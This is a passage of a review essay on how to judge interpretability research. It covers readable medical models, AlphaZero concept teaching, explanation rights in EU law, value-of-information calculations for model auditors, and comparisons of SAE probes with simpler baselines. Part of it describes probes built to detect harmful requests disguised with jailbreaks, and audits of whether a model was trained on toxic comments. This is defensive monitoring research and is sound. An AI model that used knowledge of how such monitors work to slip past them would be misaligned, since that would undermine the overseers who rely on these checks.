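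Much of this dispute depends on how far interpretability has advanced AI. If Mosbach and colleagues' respondents are right that the field has slightly sped up progress without making much of it possible, then both the harm Segerie fears and the benefit Potts describes were small up to 2024. They would probably grow together. A safety funder also doesn't have to treat every improvement the same way. Making a model cheaper to run mostly lets people do more with it, while the case for accepting the risk is more obvious for a method that reduces hallucinations.

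### Helping professionals decide

The asthma example that Lipton used as a warning came from a large American project in the mid-1990s. Its aim was to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain what happened. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so guessing gives 0.5.)

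The project didn't use the neural networks on patients. A less accurate system that learned readable rules had found that asthma patients were less likely to die, which was true only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They could have fixed this, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they couldn't find out what else the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women had also received especially aggressive treatment, and the networks would recommend sending them home. So the project went ahead only with models that people could read. The logistic regression had learned the same thing about asthma, but the researchers could correct it by changing a single weight.

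Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on data from 14,199 of these patients. In symbols:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is whether the patient dies, g converts the probability of death into a risk score, and β₀ is a starting score. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one fact about the patient, such as age, raises or lowers the score, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts. The model had 46 curves and 10 pairs, and a doctor could look at all of them. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which are much harder to read. At least on this dataset, people gave up little or no accuracy to get a model they could check.

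The new model also learned that asthma lowers risk. A doctor could delete that term or redraw it so that asthma raises the score. Two other terms, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, looked suspicious for the same reason, and the original project had missed both. The curve for heart rate revealed a problem with the data. It was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because whoever prepared the data had entered normal heart rates as zero, which left no recorded values in that range.

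To see from the curves that the asthma term was dangerous, someone had to know what hospitals do with asthma patients. Other fields probably require similar expertise, and Eric Wong's closing talk at the 2025 workshop drew on collaborations with two experts in astronomy and three in healthcare.

For a hospital, a readable model succeeds if it helps doctors notice bad advice before they follow it. The usual performance score can be misleading here, because the test patients had received the same intensive care as the training patients. A model that wrongly treats asthma as protective therefore scores better on the test, and repairing it should lower its score. In lecture slides, Caruana (2022) adds that the model is already good for health insurers and needs repair only before doctors use it to choose treatment. An insurer presumably wants to predict what will happen to patients under the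 care they normally get, and under that care asthma patients do die less often.

In the pneumonia case, the project rejected its most accurate models because of one rule, which is good evidence that a readable model can change a decision. It is weaker evidence that patients benefit, because Caruana and colleagues measured their model's accuracy but not whether doctors made better decisions with it. Measuring that would take a study of users. Orgad and colleagues add that doctors need explanations that they can understand and that change little when the analysis is repeated. Even a correct explanation of a model can be too hard for doctors to understand.

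### Teaching people what a model knows

Sometimes the aim is for people to learn something they can use without the model. Segerie doubted this would work. An earlier study of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, had searched the program's activations only for concepts that people already had. Players of the board game Go do learn from programs, but by watching the moves, not by examining the weights.

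Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find knowledge in M − H, which the machine has and people don't. Kim is one of the authors. They assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction, v, in AlphaZero's activations. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares many possible continuations. The researchers took the continuation that it preferred and one that it rejected, and searched for the v that solves this problem:

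minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t

Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations at step t of the preferred and rejected continuations. The constraint requires the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred continuation as in the rejected one at every step. They reversed this constraint for plans that avoid something. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, keeps most of the entries at zero.

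This produced far too many candidates, so the researchers checked whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. Training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then removed 27.1% of the rest because activations from human games could account for these concepts about as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games.

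Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first solved the puzzles without help, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
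| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king. It then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Because of the weakness, AlphaZero could give up its queen a few moves later for two less valuable pieces and a long-term advantage. On the four puzzles for this concept, the grandmaster went from no correct answers to two.

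The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, got worse on two and stayed the same on three. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because changes this uneven imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement is still likely to be real, but it is less certain than the paper suggests.

It is also unclear why the players improved. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves, but argue that world champions do this anyway. A second group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions could have helped settle the question, as random positions did for the AI student, but there are few world champions to recruit.

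The players saw only positions and moves, much like the Go players in Segerie's example, with no name or description of any concept. The researchers used v to choose the positions. Even they found it hard to say exactly what the concept behind the queen sacrifice was. This is fine for teaching, because chess players have always learned from examples, but it would be much less satisfactory for a safety team that needed to know what AlphaZero was planning. Bau calls the paper very important, which fits the priority Bau gives to empowerment.

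### Meeting legal duties

A lender with a legal duty to explain its decisions needs an explanation that a court or regulator will accept. In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. It also requires safeguards, including the right to have a human intervene. Article 22 doesn't itself require an explanation, but an applicant who wants to challenge a refusal will probably need one.

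Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when an organisation uses the system's output to make a decision that significantly affects someone, and that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's association, notes in *New application dates high risk AI system rules* that AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk, so the bank's network would probably qualify.

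It is less clear when this right takes effect. A July 2026 amendment postponed the main requirements for systems like the bank's to 2 December 2027. According to *Digital Omnibus AI*, a summary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, so applicants may already have the right. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part, so a bank could argue that Article 86 doesn't cover any systems until those rules take effect.

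The bank could describe the network's role without any interpretability research, by saying that the network scores each application and a clerk checks the ones the probe flags. The main elements of the decision are harder to explain. Under the old points rule, the bank could have listed income, time in the job and debts, with the points for each. For the network it would need something like SHAP, which always produces a list but doesn't guarantee that the list reflects how the network reached its decision. But Article 86 doesn't explicitly require an explanation to show people how to get approved, so lists that did badly in Cheon and colleagues' tests might still be acceptable.

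Regulators may also want to verify a company's claims about a whole model, such as that it contains no dangerous mechanism. Orgad and colleagues say such verification is largely an unsolved problem, even for models whose weights are public. They would judge interpretability for policymakers by whether it makes new kinds of oversight feasible, costs less than blunt measures such as pausing deployment, and makes sense to non-experts.

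### Understanding thought itself

In Bau's scientific view, humans were until recently the only clear example of rational thought. AI is a second, and researchers can take it apart and inspect every calculation. Bau wants them to use it to study questions such as what belief and meaning are. Researchers have already studied how models store facts and how they represent meaning independently of any one language.

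For this purpose, an explanation has to be true but doesn't have to be useful. A developer can improve a model by acting on a mistaken theory, but a scientist who accepts that theory has learned something false. Bau defends research done out of curiosity, even if nobody has a practical reason to want the answers.

Some of it could still be actionable in Orgad and colleagues' sense. Potts says interpretability is opening up research in linguistics and cognitive science. If a linguist runs a new experiment on human speakers because of a finding about how a model represents meaning, somebody outside interpretability has acted on that finding.

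## Write the decision down: what a finding is worth to a decision-maker

Even if we know who will act on a finding and why, we still have to decide what would count as success. Someone on a safety team might audit a language model to find out whether it learned from toxic comments. Hullman points out that this task could mean a dozen things, depending on what the auditor sees, how common bad models are, and how the researchers score the answers. The definition from Orgad and colleagues doesn't specify these details. Statisticians have had a way to specify them since the 1950s, and *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2026) applies it to explanations and interpretability tools.

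### The parts of a decision

To write a decision down, someone has to specify five things.

| Part | What it is | For the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| State, s | The unknown fact that determines which action is right | Whether the model learned from toxic comments ("bad") or not ("good") |
| Action, a | What the person can choose | Flag the model or pass it |
| Signal, v | What the person sees before choosing | Whether a tool that reads the model's activations raises an alarm |
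| Scoring rule, u(a, s) | How good each action is in each state | 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one |
| Joint distribution, p(v, s) | How often each signal occurs together with each state | How many bad and good models there are, and how often each kind sets off the alarm |

Without the signal, the auditor can't tell the models apart and has to treat them all alike. The best possible average score is then

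R₀ = maxₐ Σₛ p(s) u(a, s)

With the signal, the auditor can choose a different action for each reading, so the best possible average score is

R₁ = Σᵥ p(v) maxₐ Σₛ p(s | v) u(a, s)

Here p(s | v) is the probability of state s after the auditor sees signal v. The value of information is R₁ − R₀. It can't be negative for an ideal decision-maker, who would ignore a signal that didn't help, but real people sometimes do worse with a signal than without one.

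### What the alarm is worth

Suppose the tool raises an alarm for 80% of bad models and 20% of good ones, and that 30 out of every 100 models are bad. Without the tool, the auditor's best policy is to pass everything, which gives the right verdict on the 70 good models. The tool raises alarms for 24 bad models (80% of 30) and 14 good ones (20% of 70), so flagging these 38 is right 24 times. It raises no alarm for the other 6 bad models and 56 good ones, so passing these is right 56 times. Accuracy rises from 0.70 to (24 + 56)/100 = 0.80, so the tool is worth 0.10 in accuracy.

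Now suppose that only 10 in 100 models are bad. Passing every model gives an accuracy of 0.90. The alarm goes off for 8 bad models and 18 good ones, so a model that sets it off is still more likely to be good than bad, and the auditor should pass it. An auditor who rejected every model that set off the alarm would be right about 8 bad models and 72 good ones, an accuracy of only 0.80. The tool is worth nothing in this case because the best accuracy with it is still 0.90.

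The tool is as informative as before. An alarm raises the auditor's probability that a model is bad from 10% to 31% (8 out of 26), which is a lot to learn from one reading. But an auditor who cares only about accuracy should flag a model only when that probability is above 50%, so the alarm doesn't change the decision.

Accuracy treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. Suppose instead that a false alarm costs 1 and a missed bad model costs 10. With 10 bad models in 100, passing everything costs 10 × 10 = 100, or 1.00 per model. Flagging everything costs 90 × 1 = 90, or 0.90 per model, so that is the best policy without the tool. With the tool, the auditor compares the costs for each reading:

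- **Alarm (8 bad, 18 good):** flagging costs 18 and passing costs 80, so the auditor flags.
- **Quiet (2 bad, 72 good):** flagging costs 72 and passing costs 20, so the auditor passes.

The total is 18 + 20 = 38, or 0.38 per model. The tool that was worth nothing now saves 0.52 per model.

The same change in costs makes the tool useless when 30% of models are bad, because the auditor should then flag every model whatever the tool reports. Flagging every model costs 70. The tool raises no alarm on 6 bad models and 56 good ones, and passing these would cost 60, while flagging them would cost 56.

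| Share of bad models | What the auditor wants | Best without the tool | Best with the tool | Value of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | High accuracy | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 10% | High accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 30% | Low cost, with a miss costing 10 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 10% | Low cost, with a miss costing 10 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.52 |

A safety team therefore can't decide whether to use the tool if a paper reports only its detection rates (80% and 20%). The team also needs to know how common bad models are and how serious the tool's mistakes are.

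People often don't know their costs exactly. Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for a range of scoring rules and looking at the worst case. This tool's worst-case value is zero because some auditors need more certainty than it can give. The same is true of any tool that always leaves some doubt. The method is more useful for comparing tools. If one tool does at least as well as another under every rule in the range, it is at least as good for any decision about the same question.

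The value of information averages over every reading the tool could give, so it also counts audits that find nothing, which are awkward for a definition based on what people would have done otherwise. When missing a bad model does serious harm and 10% of models are bad, the auditor would have flagged every model anyway, so an alarm changes nothing. All of the benefit comes from the 74 readings with no alarm, which let the auditor pass those models instead of flagging them.

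R₀ is the lowest cost anyone could achieve without the tool, and a particular auditor may have been doing worse. An auditor who had been passing every model would cut the cost from 1.00 to 0.38 by using the tool well. But 0.10 of that improvement would have been available without the tool, if someone had explained the costs and told the auditor how common bad models are.

### Why an explanation can't raise the ceiling

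At the bank, a clerk who decides on a loan sees the application, x, and the network's prediction, ŷ. The bank could add a SHAP list, z, which a computer calculates from the application and the prediction, using a network that stays the same for every applicant. If s is whether the applicant will repay, then

p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ)

Someone who had already extracted all the information in the application and the prediction would learn nothing from the list. Guo and colleagues prove from this that such an explanation can't raise the best possible score. The prediction can't raise it either if the clerk sees everything the network sees, because the network calculates ŷ from x.

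So the ceiling is the same whether the bank chooses SHAP, LIME or any other explanation of this kind. Hullman concludes that researchers should check how much the available information could improve decisions in a task before they test anything on it. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. An ideal decision-maker who could see the patient's information would score about 0.12 higher than one who treated every patient alike, an improvement of roughly 25%. If this gap were close to zero, the task would be of little use for comparing explanations.

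The ideal decision-maker in this argument knows exactly how often each kind of applicant repays, but no clerk does. An explanation can be useful to a clerk even if it adds no information, just as the answer to 7,919 × 6,841 is useful to most people even though the question already determines it. Guo and colleagues describe two ways in which such a redundant explanation can help. First, people may overlook or misread some of the information they have, so a clerk who skimmed past a debt might notice it at the top of a SHAP list. Second, they may understand the case but still choose badly, and the explanation may help them judge whether to trust the prediction.

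Before running a full experiment, researchers can collect people's decisions without the explanation and estimate how much an ideal decision-maker could improve on them. Guo and colleagues tried this on data from two older studies. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Their unaided judgements captured only about a fifth of the available improvement. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. In the other study, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost no information that people's decisions didn't already reflect, and they changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points.

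These results fit the theory, but Guo and colleagues already knew how both studies had turned out. Highlighting ten random words in the hotel reviews also raised accuracy by 7 points, with a margin of error that overlaps that of the real highlights. Much of the benefit may have come from something other than what the explanation showed about the model.

### When the model's internals add information

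The ceiling argument assumes that x and ŷ determine the explanation, whatever the state is. That is reasonable for the clerk, because the bank uses one network and the unknown fact concerns the applicant. It fails for the auditor, whose unknown fact concerns the model. Two models might give the same polite reply to the same prompt, while only one has activations that the tool associates with insults. An auditor who sees only the prompt and the reply can't tell the models apart, but one who also sees the tool's output might.

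Hullman writes that an explanation can at best help people extract information already implicit in a model's inputs and outputs. That is too strong for audits of this kind. For outsiders without access to the model's weights, a reading of its activations would be new information, both in principle and in practice. An auditor with the weights could calculate the activations for any prompt, so in principle the reading would add no new information. But that auditor would still need help extracting information from the weights, because nobody can make sense of billions of numbers unaided.

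Guo and colleagues' audit experiment illustrates the exception. They trained two small language models, one with toxic comments and one without, and picked one at random for each test prompt, so the prompt alone couldn't reveal which model was in use. An SAE's features, with short descriptions of what each seemed to represent, were highly informative about which model was in use. The three most important provided nearly all the information that an ideal auditor could have used.

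The actual auditors used little of it. Their accuracy didn't improve with one or two features, rose by 2 points with three, and rose by 4 points with five. Guo and colleagues simulated these auditors with a language model, Qwen3-14B, so the result shows that useful information can go unused, but not how much of it a human auditor would use.

### What happens when people get explanations

Most experiments with real people concern problems like the clerk's, in which an AI gives advice about a case and a person makes the final decision. In 2024, Vaccaro and co-workers combined 370 results from 74 studies of people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations didn't change that.

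Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suspected that the participants never had a chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions in which people found out whether their answers were right. Berger and colleagues re-analysed the results using Hedges' g, which measures a difference in standard deviations. When people had explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, they seemed to do better (g = 0.30), but this estimate comes from only 24 results and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48.

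The negative figure comes from comparing teams that had explanations with the better of the person and the AI alone, not with the same teams without explanations, so it doesn't mean that explanations made people worse. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so the ones that provided it may have differed in other ways.

A newer experiment gives some reason to doubt that feedback is enough. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 320 people online. Each participant guessed 20 times, either whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student passed a class, and learned after each guess whether it was correct. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o. Three of the four groups also saw its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

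The explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy (p = 0.44), but they did affect how often people followed the AI. People who saw neutral explanations followed it significantly more often than those who saw only the prediction. In an unplanned follow-up analysis, agreement with wrong predictions rose at least as much as agreement with right ones, which would explain why accuracy stayed the same. Twenty guesses may be too few for people to learn much about the AI, so feedback could still help over a longer period.

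GPT-4o's text gives plausible reasons for a prediction, but those reasons may have played no part in producing it, so the text also isn't the kind of explanation most interpretability researchers would want.

Experiments with doctors have had somewhat better results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from scans and short descriptions. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

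Part of the 7.2 points may have come from better diagnoses. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it didn't. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's answers were correct. It was no longer statistically significant when they looked only at cases where all three kinds of output were equally right or wrong, but that left fewer cases, and the AI's help often mattered less in those.

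The kind of explanation also affected how often radiologists accepted bad advice. When both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, accepted the top one 80% of the time, compared with about 30% in the other two groups. The list seems to have made a wrong answer more convincing, even though listing alternatives is supposed to stop doctors from settling on an answer too early.

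Dermatologists have tested explanations that are closer to interpretability research. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, used a network trained to recognise the characteristics dermatologists look for and mark where they appear in an image. Seventy-six dermatologists each judged 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles, first with only the AI's diagnosis and then with its explanations as well. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of melanomas and moles they got right, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

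But the dermatologists judged the same images both times, and the explanations always came second, so some of the gain could have come from having another look. Chanda and colleagues could have ruled this out by giving a second group the same images twice without explanations.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes another experiment in which adding explanations to an AI's predictions barely improved accuracy. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a map of the pixels that had influenced it. The second increase wasn't statistically significant. Only eight of the review's studies (15.7%) had a low risk of bias.

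Explanations in terms that doctors already use may work better than pixel maps, as Orgad and colleagues would expect, but these experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether they do.

### Scoring people by a rule they never heard

An experiment can also mislead if the participants and the researchers have different goals. Suppose researchers tell auditors that 10% of the 100 models they will review are bad, and that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Without the tool, a sensible auditor flags all 100 models. With it, the auditor flags the 26 that set off the alarm and passes the rest. If the researchers count correct verdicts, the auditor is right 10 times without the tool and 80 times with it. They could report that the tool raised accuracy by 70 percentage points, although an auditor who only wanted to be accurate could have scored 90% without it by passing every model.

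The mismatch can also make good decisions look like mistakes. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, imagine a study in which people decide whether to book flights. Participants who book a flight earn 50 cents if it leaves on time and lose $1 if it is delayed. Those who decline lose 50 cents if it leaves on time and earn 80 cents if it is delayed. For a flight with a 40% chance of delay, booking loses 10 cents on average (0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100), while declining earns 2 cents (0.4 × 80 − 0.6 × 50). A participant should therefore decline, but researchers who score accuracy would expect them to book, because the flight will probably leave on time.

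Hullman and colleagues checked for such problems in 39 studies that had drawn conclusions about flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions. Only seven gave participants enough information in every condition to work out the best answer, and another three did so in some conditions. Only seven consistently scored answers by the same rule they used to reward participants, while 25 didn't. The studies date from 2018 to 2021, so newer ones may be better.

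A study with this flaw can still show that explanations raised accuracy, if it assigned them at random. But the people without explanations may have been pursuing a different goal, so the study doesn't establish that they were deciding badly. In the experiments with doctors, balanced accuracy gives a missed melanoma and a false alarm equal weight when there are equal numbers of melanomas and moles, but a missed melanoma is usually much worse for patients.

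Hullman also recommends asking people for their beliefs as well as their decisions. Suppose 10% of models are bad, and an auditor who wants to be accurate flags a model after an alarm. If the auditor puts the chance that the model is bad at 80%, they have probably ignored how rare bad models are. If they correctly put it at 31% but flag the model anyway, they have understood the tool but chosen the wrong action. A better explanation might help in the first case but probably not in the second. To encourage honest answers, researchers can reward people using a proper scoring rule, under which reporting what they believe maximizes their expected reward.

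### When someone has written down the wrong decision

This requires someone to list the possible states and actions in advance, but nobody would have listed some of the most useful findings. Researchers examining the pneumonia model's curves discovered that normal heart rates were missing from the data. If they had defined the decision beforehand as "admit the patient or send them home", the calculation would not have accounted for that discovery.

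An explanation can also change what a person wants. One reader of Hullman's earlier blog post, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, imagined an AI counsellor that advises a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it. If the explanation is that the department mistreats women, some students might choose the major out of indignation. Their choices would score worse on the measure of regret, but they would have learned something that mattered to them. Another reader suggested that radiologists who are legally responsible for their diagnoses might refuse to use an AI they can't question, so explanations could be worth having even if their only effect were to make doctors willing to use the AI.

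The radiologist's case fits the theory if we also count whether to use the AI at all as a decision. The student's case is harder to fit because the explanation changes the scoring rule. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover explanations that are valuable because they reveal that the decision was specified wrongly, but thought that much research on explanations had unclear goals even when the decision was straightforward.

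## Compare with simpler methods

The auditor's tool in the previous section reduced the loss by 0.52 per model compared with having no tool. Suppose the auditor could also ask each model a fixed list of provocative questions, which would catch 70% of bad models and wrongly flag 20% of good ones. With 10 bad models in 100, the questions would miss 3 bad models and flag 18 good ones. If each miss counts as a loss of 10 and each false alarm as a loss of 1, the total loss is 48, or 0.48 per model. The tool, which reads activations, brings this down to 0.38. For an auditor who already has the questions, switching to the tool therefore reduces the loss by only 0.10 per model, which may not justify the tool if it is expensive to build. Using both might do better than either alone, but only if they miss different models.

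Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who works on AI safety, makes a similar point with a fable about truth serum. Some neuroscientists have long hoped that their field would produce one, but as far as Marks knows, nothing it has produced works better than alcohol. (Marks admits to knowing little about neuroscience.) The field may well have made progress towards a truth serum, but until it produces something that works better than alcohol, outsiders can't easily tell how many more discoveries it needs.

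### What a method has to beat

Marks wants more interpretability researchers, though not all, to show that their methods beat other methods on a downstream task, one whose goal can be stated without mentioning interpretability. Making a model more honest is a downstream task, but finding the circuit for a behaviour isn't, because only interpretability research could do it. Someone with a new method for making models more honest that uses activations and examples of honest answers should compare it with telling the model to be honest, putting the examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning on them.

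Marks distinguishes three kinds of demonstration. In a fair fight, researchers set limits, such as what data can be used, and compare their method with others that follow the same limits. In a no-holds-barred contest, the competing methods can include anything, even collecting new data that eliminates the problem. The most demanding kind is use in the wild, on a problem someone has actually encountered. Anthropic's analysis of activations during a safety audit of Claude, which Orgad and colleagues rate highly, is probably an example of this last kind.

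Marks mainly asks that interpretability methods be compared fairly with other methods, and accepts toy problems for this purpose. The comparison is meant to check that an insight is real and matters. A mistaken insight should fail when someone tries to use it, so solving a problem that no other method can solve is evidence that the insight is sound. Whether the problem is likely to come up in practice is a separate question, which Marks thinks people can partly settle by argument.

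A fair comparison in which no method can use new reviews is less useful to the hotel chain. The chain can collect more reviews, so a method that performs best only without them doesn't help it.

### Removing gender from a classifier

One of Marks's own papers shows how hard it is to know whether a fair comparison included the best simpler method. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) wanted a classifier that could tell from a short biography whether someone was a professor or a nurse. In their training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could get everything right by learning gender instead. They then tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. They ruled out training on labelled biographies of female professors or male nurses.

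Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Train the classifier on the activations of a small language model, Pythia-70M, and use SAEs to find the features that affect its verdicts most. There were 67.
2. Have a person look at the text that activates each feature and judge whether it has anything to do with the profession. The researchers rejected 55, including features that promote words associated with women.
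3. Switch off the rejected features.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same data with those features still off.

The original classifier got 61.9% of professions right on the balanced test. SHIFT raised this to 88.5%, and to 93.1% with retraining, which matched a classifier trained on balanced data. The only competing method the researchers could think of, a classifier whose only input is how closely a biography relates to a list of named concepts, reached 83.3%. They also tried SHIFT with neurons instead of SAE features, but gave up because they couldn't tell what the neurons did.

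A year later, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* (2025) reported a much simpler method, which deletes the pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and then trains a classifier on what remains.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy on the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| Named concepts only | 83.3% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% |
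| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Deleting gendered words | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

The simple method did this well only with activations from an early layer of Pythia. With the layer that SHIFT used, it reached 86.5%. Even so, SHIFT seems to have worked mostly by detecting particular words. Ten of the 55 rejected features came from the very start of the network, before it combines words with their context. Switching off only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy, nearly as good as switching off all 55. Switching off only the other 45 gave 84%, but accuracy on the worst group fell to 58.5%.

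Marks accepts the result and now worries that SHIFT is just "fancy token deletion", a concern that will stand until someone finds a task where SHIFT succeeds and deleting words fails. Marks also says that if any method were allowed, SHIFT would certainly lose to collecting or generating extra data about gender.

The original experiment still showed that SHIFT avoided one way it could have failed, since the classifier didn't relearn gender from the information left after the features were switched off. A comment on the 2025 post adds that SHIFT can reveal a shortcut nobody had noticed, while people can delete gendered words only if they already suspect that gender is the problem. But the researchers knew about gender when they judged the features, so the experiment doesn't show how well SHIFT reveals unnoticed shortcuts. The post attributes the problem to an overly easy dataset, not to SHIFT.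 It mentions later studies with promising results on harder datasets, though these were still fairly artificial.

### Sparse autoencoders against a plain probe

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 working on SAEs. It was hard to tell whether the SAEs were improving, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare an SAE's features with. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results of the team's attempt to use SAEs for something else.

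The task was to detect requests with harmful intent, including those disguised with jailbreaks, which are text meant to get around a model's refusals. The team expected an ordinary probe, which can use every number in the activations, to learn coincidental patterns in its training data. They expected a probe limited to a few SAE features to learn fewer of these patterns and so work better on unfamiliar requests.

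They used activations from Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. The team added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests and made others harmless by changing the question, for instance to "How many words are in the following text?" The 3,850 examples in the final test came from different collections and used jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the probes' training data.

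The ordinary probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the final test, so it almost always ranked a harmful request above a harmless one. A probe that used the best single SAE feature couldn't even fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar examples, but it was noticeably worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

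The problem arose partly because the SAE discarded information. An ordinary probe trained on the SAE's sum of features scored only 0.002 lower on familiar examples than one trained on the real activations, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones.

The ordinary probe scored 0.999, which left SAEs almost no room to do better. The SAEs had also helped the team clean the training data. While looking at which SAE features best separated the two training collections, the team noticed one that responded to question marks, and realised that only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this and similar clues before training either kind of probe. Otherwise, the ordinary probe might have learned to look for question marks and done worse on the final test.

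But other researchers found that people can catch such clues without an SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared SAE probes with simpler ones on many datasets, under conditions where SAEs should have had an advantage. SAE probes sometimes did better on a single dataset. The researchers also tested whether SAEs add anything to other tools, as the auditor might with the questions, but combinations of probes that included SAEs didn't consistently beat combinations that left them out. SAEs also looked good at exposing bad data until the researchers got similar results with simpler methods. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers, who had wanted SAEs to do better, write that they were repeatedly "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs", only to see the improvement disappear after they looked hard for a strong alternative.

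Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority, at least for now. Their own experiment alone wouldn't have persuaded them, but other groups had also reported poor results using SAEs to steer models or make them forget something, and the successes mostly involved simple concepts or contrived tasks. They reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find a good use for them. They didn't think SAEs were useless, but they suspected that the field had put too much effort into them.

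*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It tested SAEs on artificial data with known true features, and three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of those features.

### Steering against asking

The obvious alternative to steering is to ask the model for what you want. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The concepts came from a public list of names for SAE features in two sizes of Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. Potts, who defended the field a few months later, is a co-author of the paper.

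For each concept, a method had to make the model work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A second language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for following the instruction (i), and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

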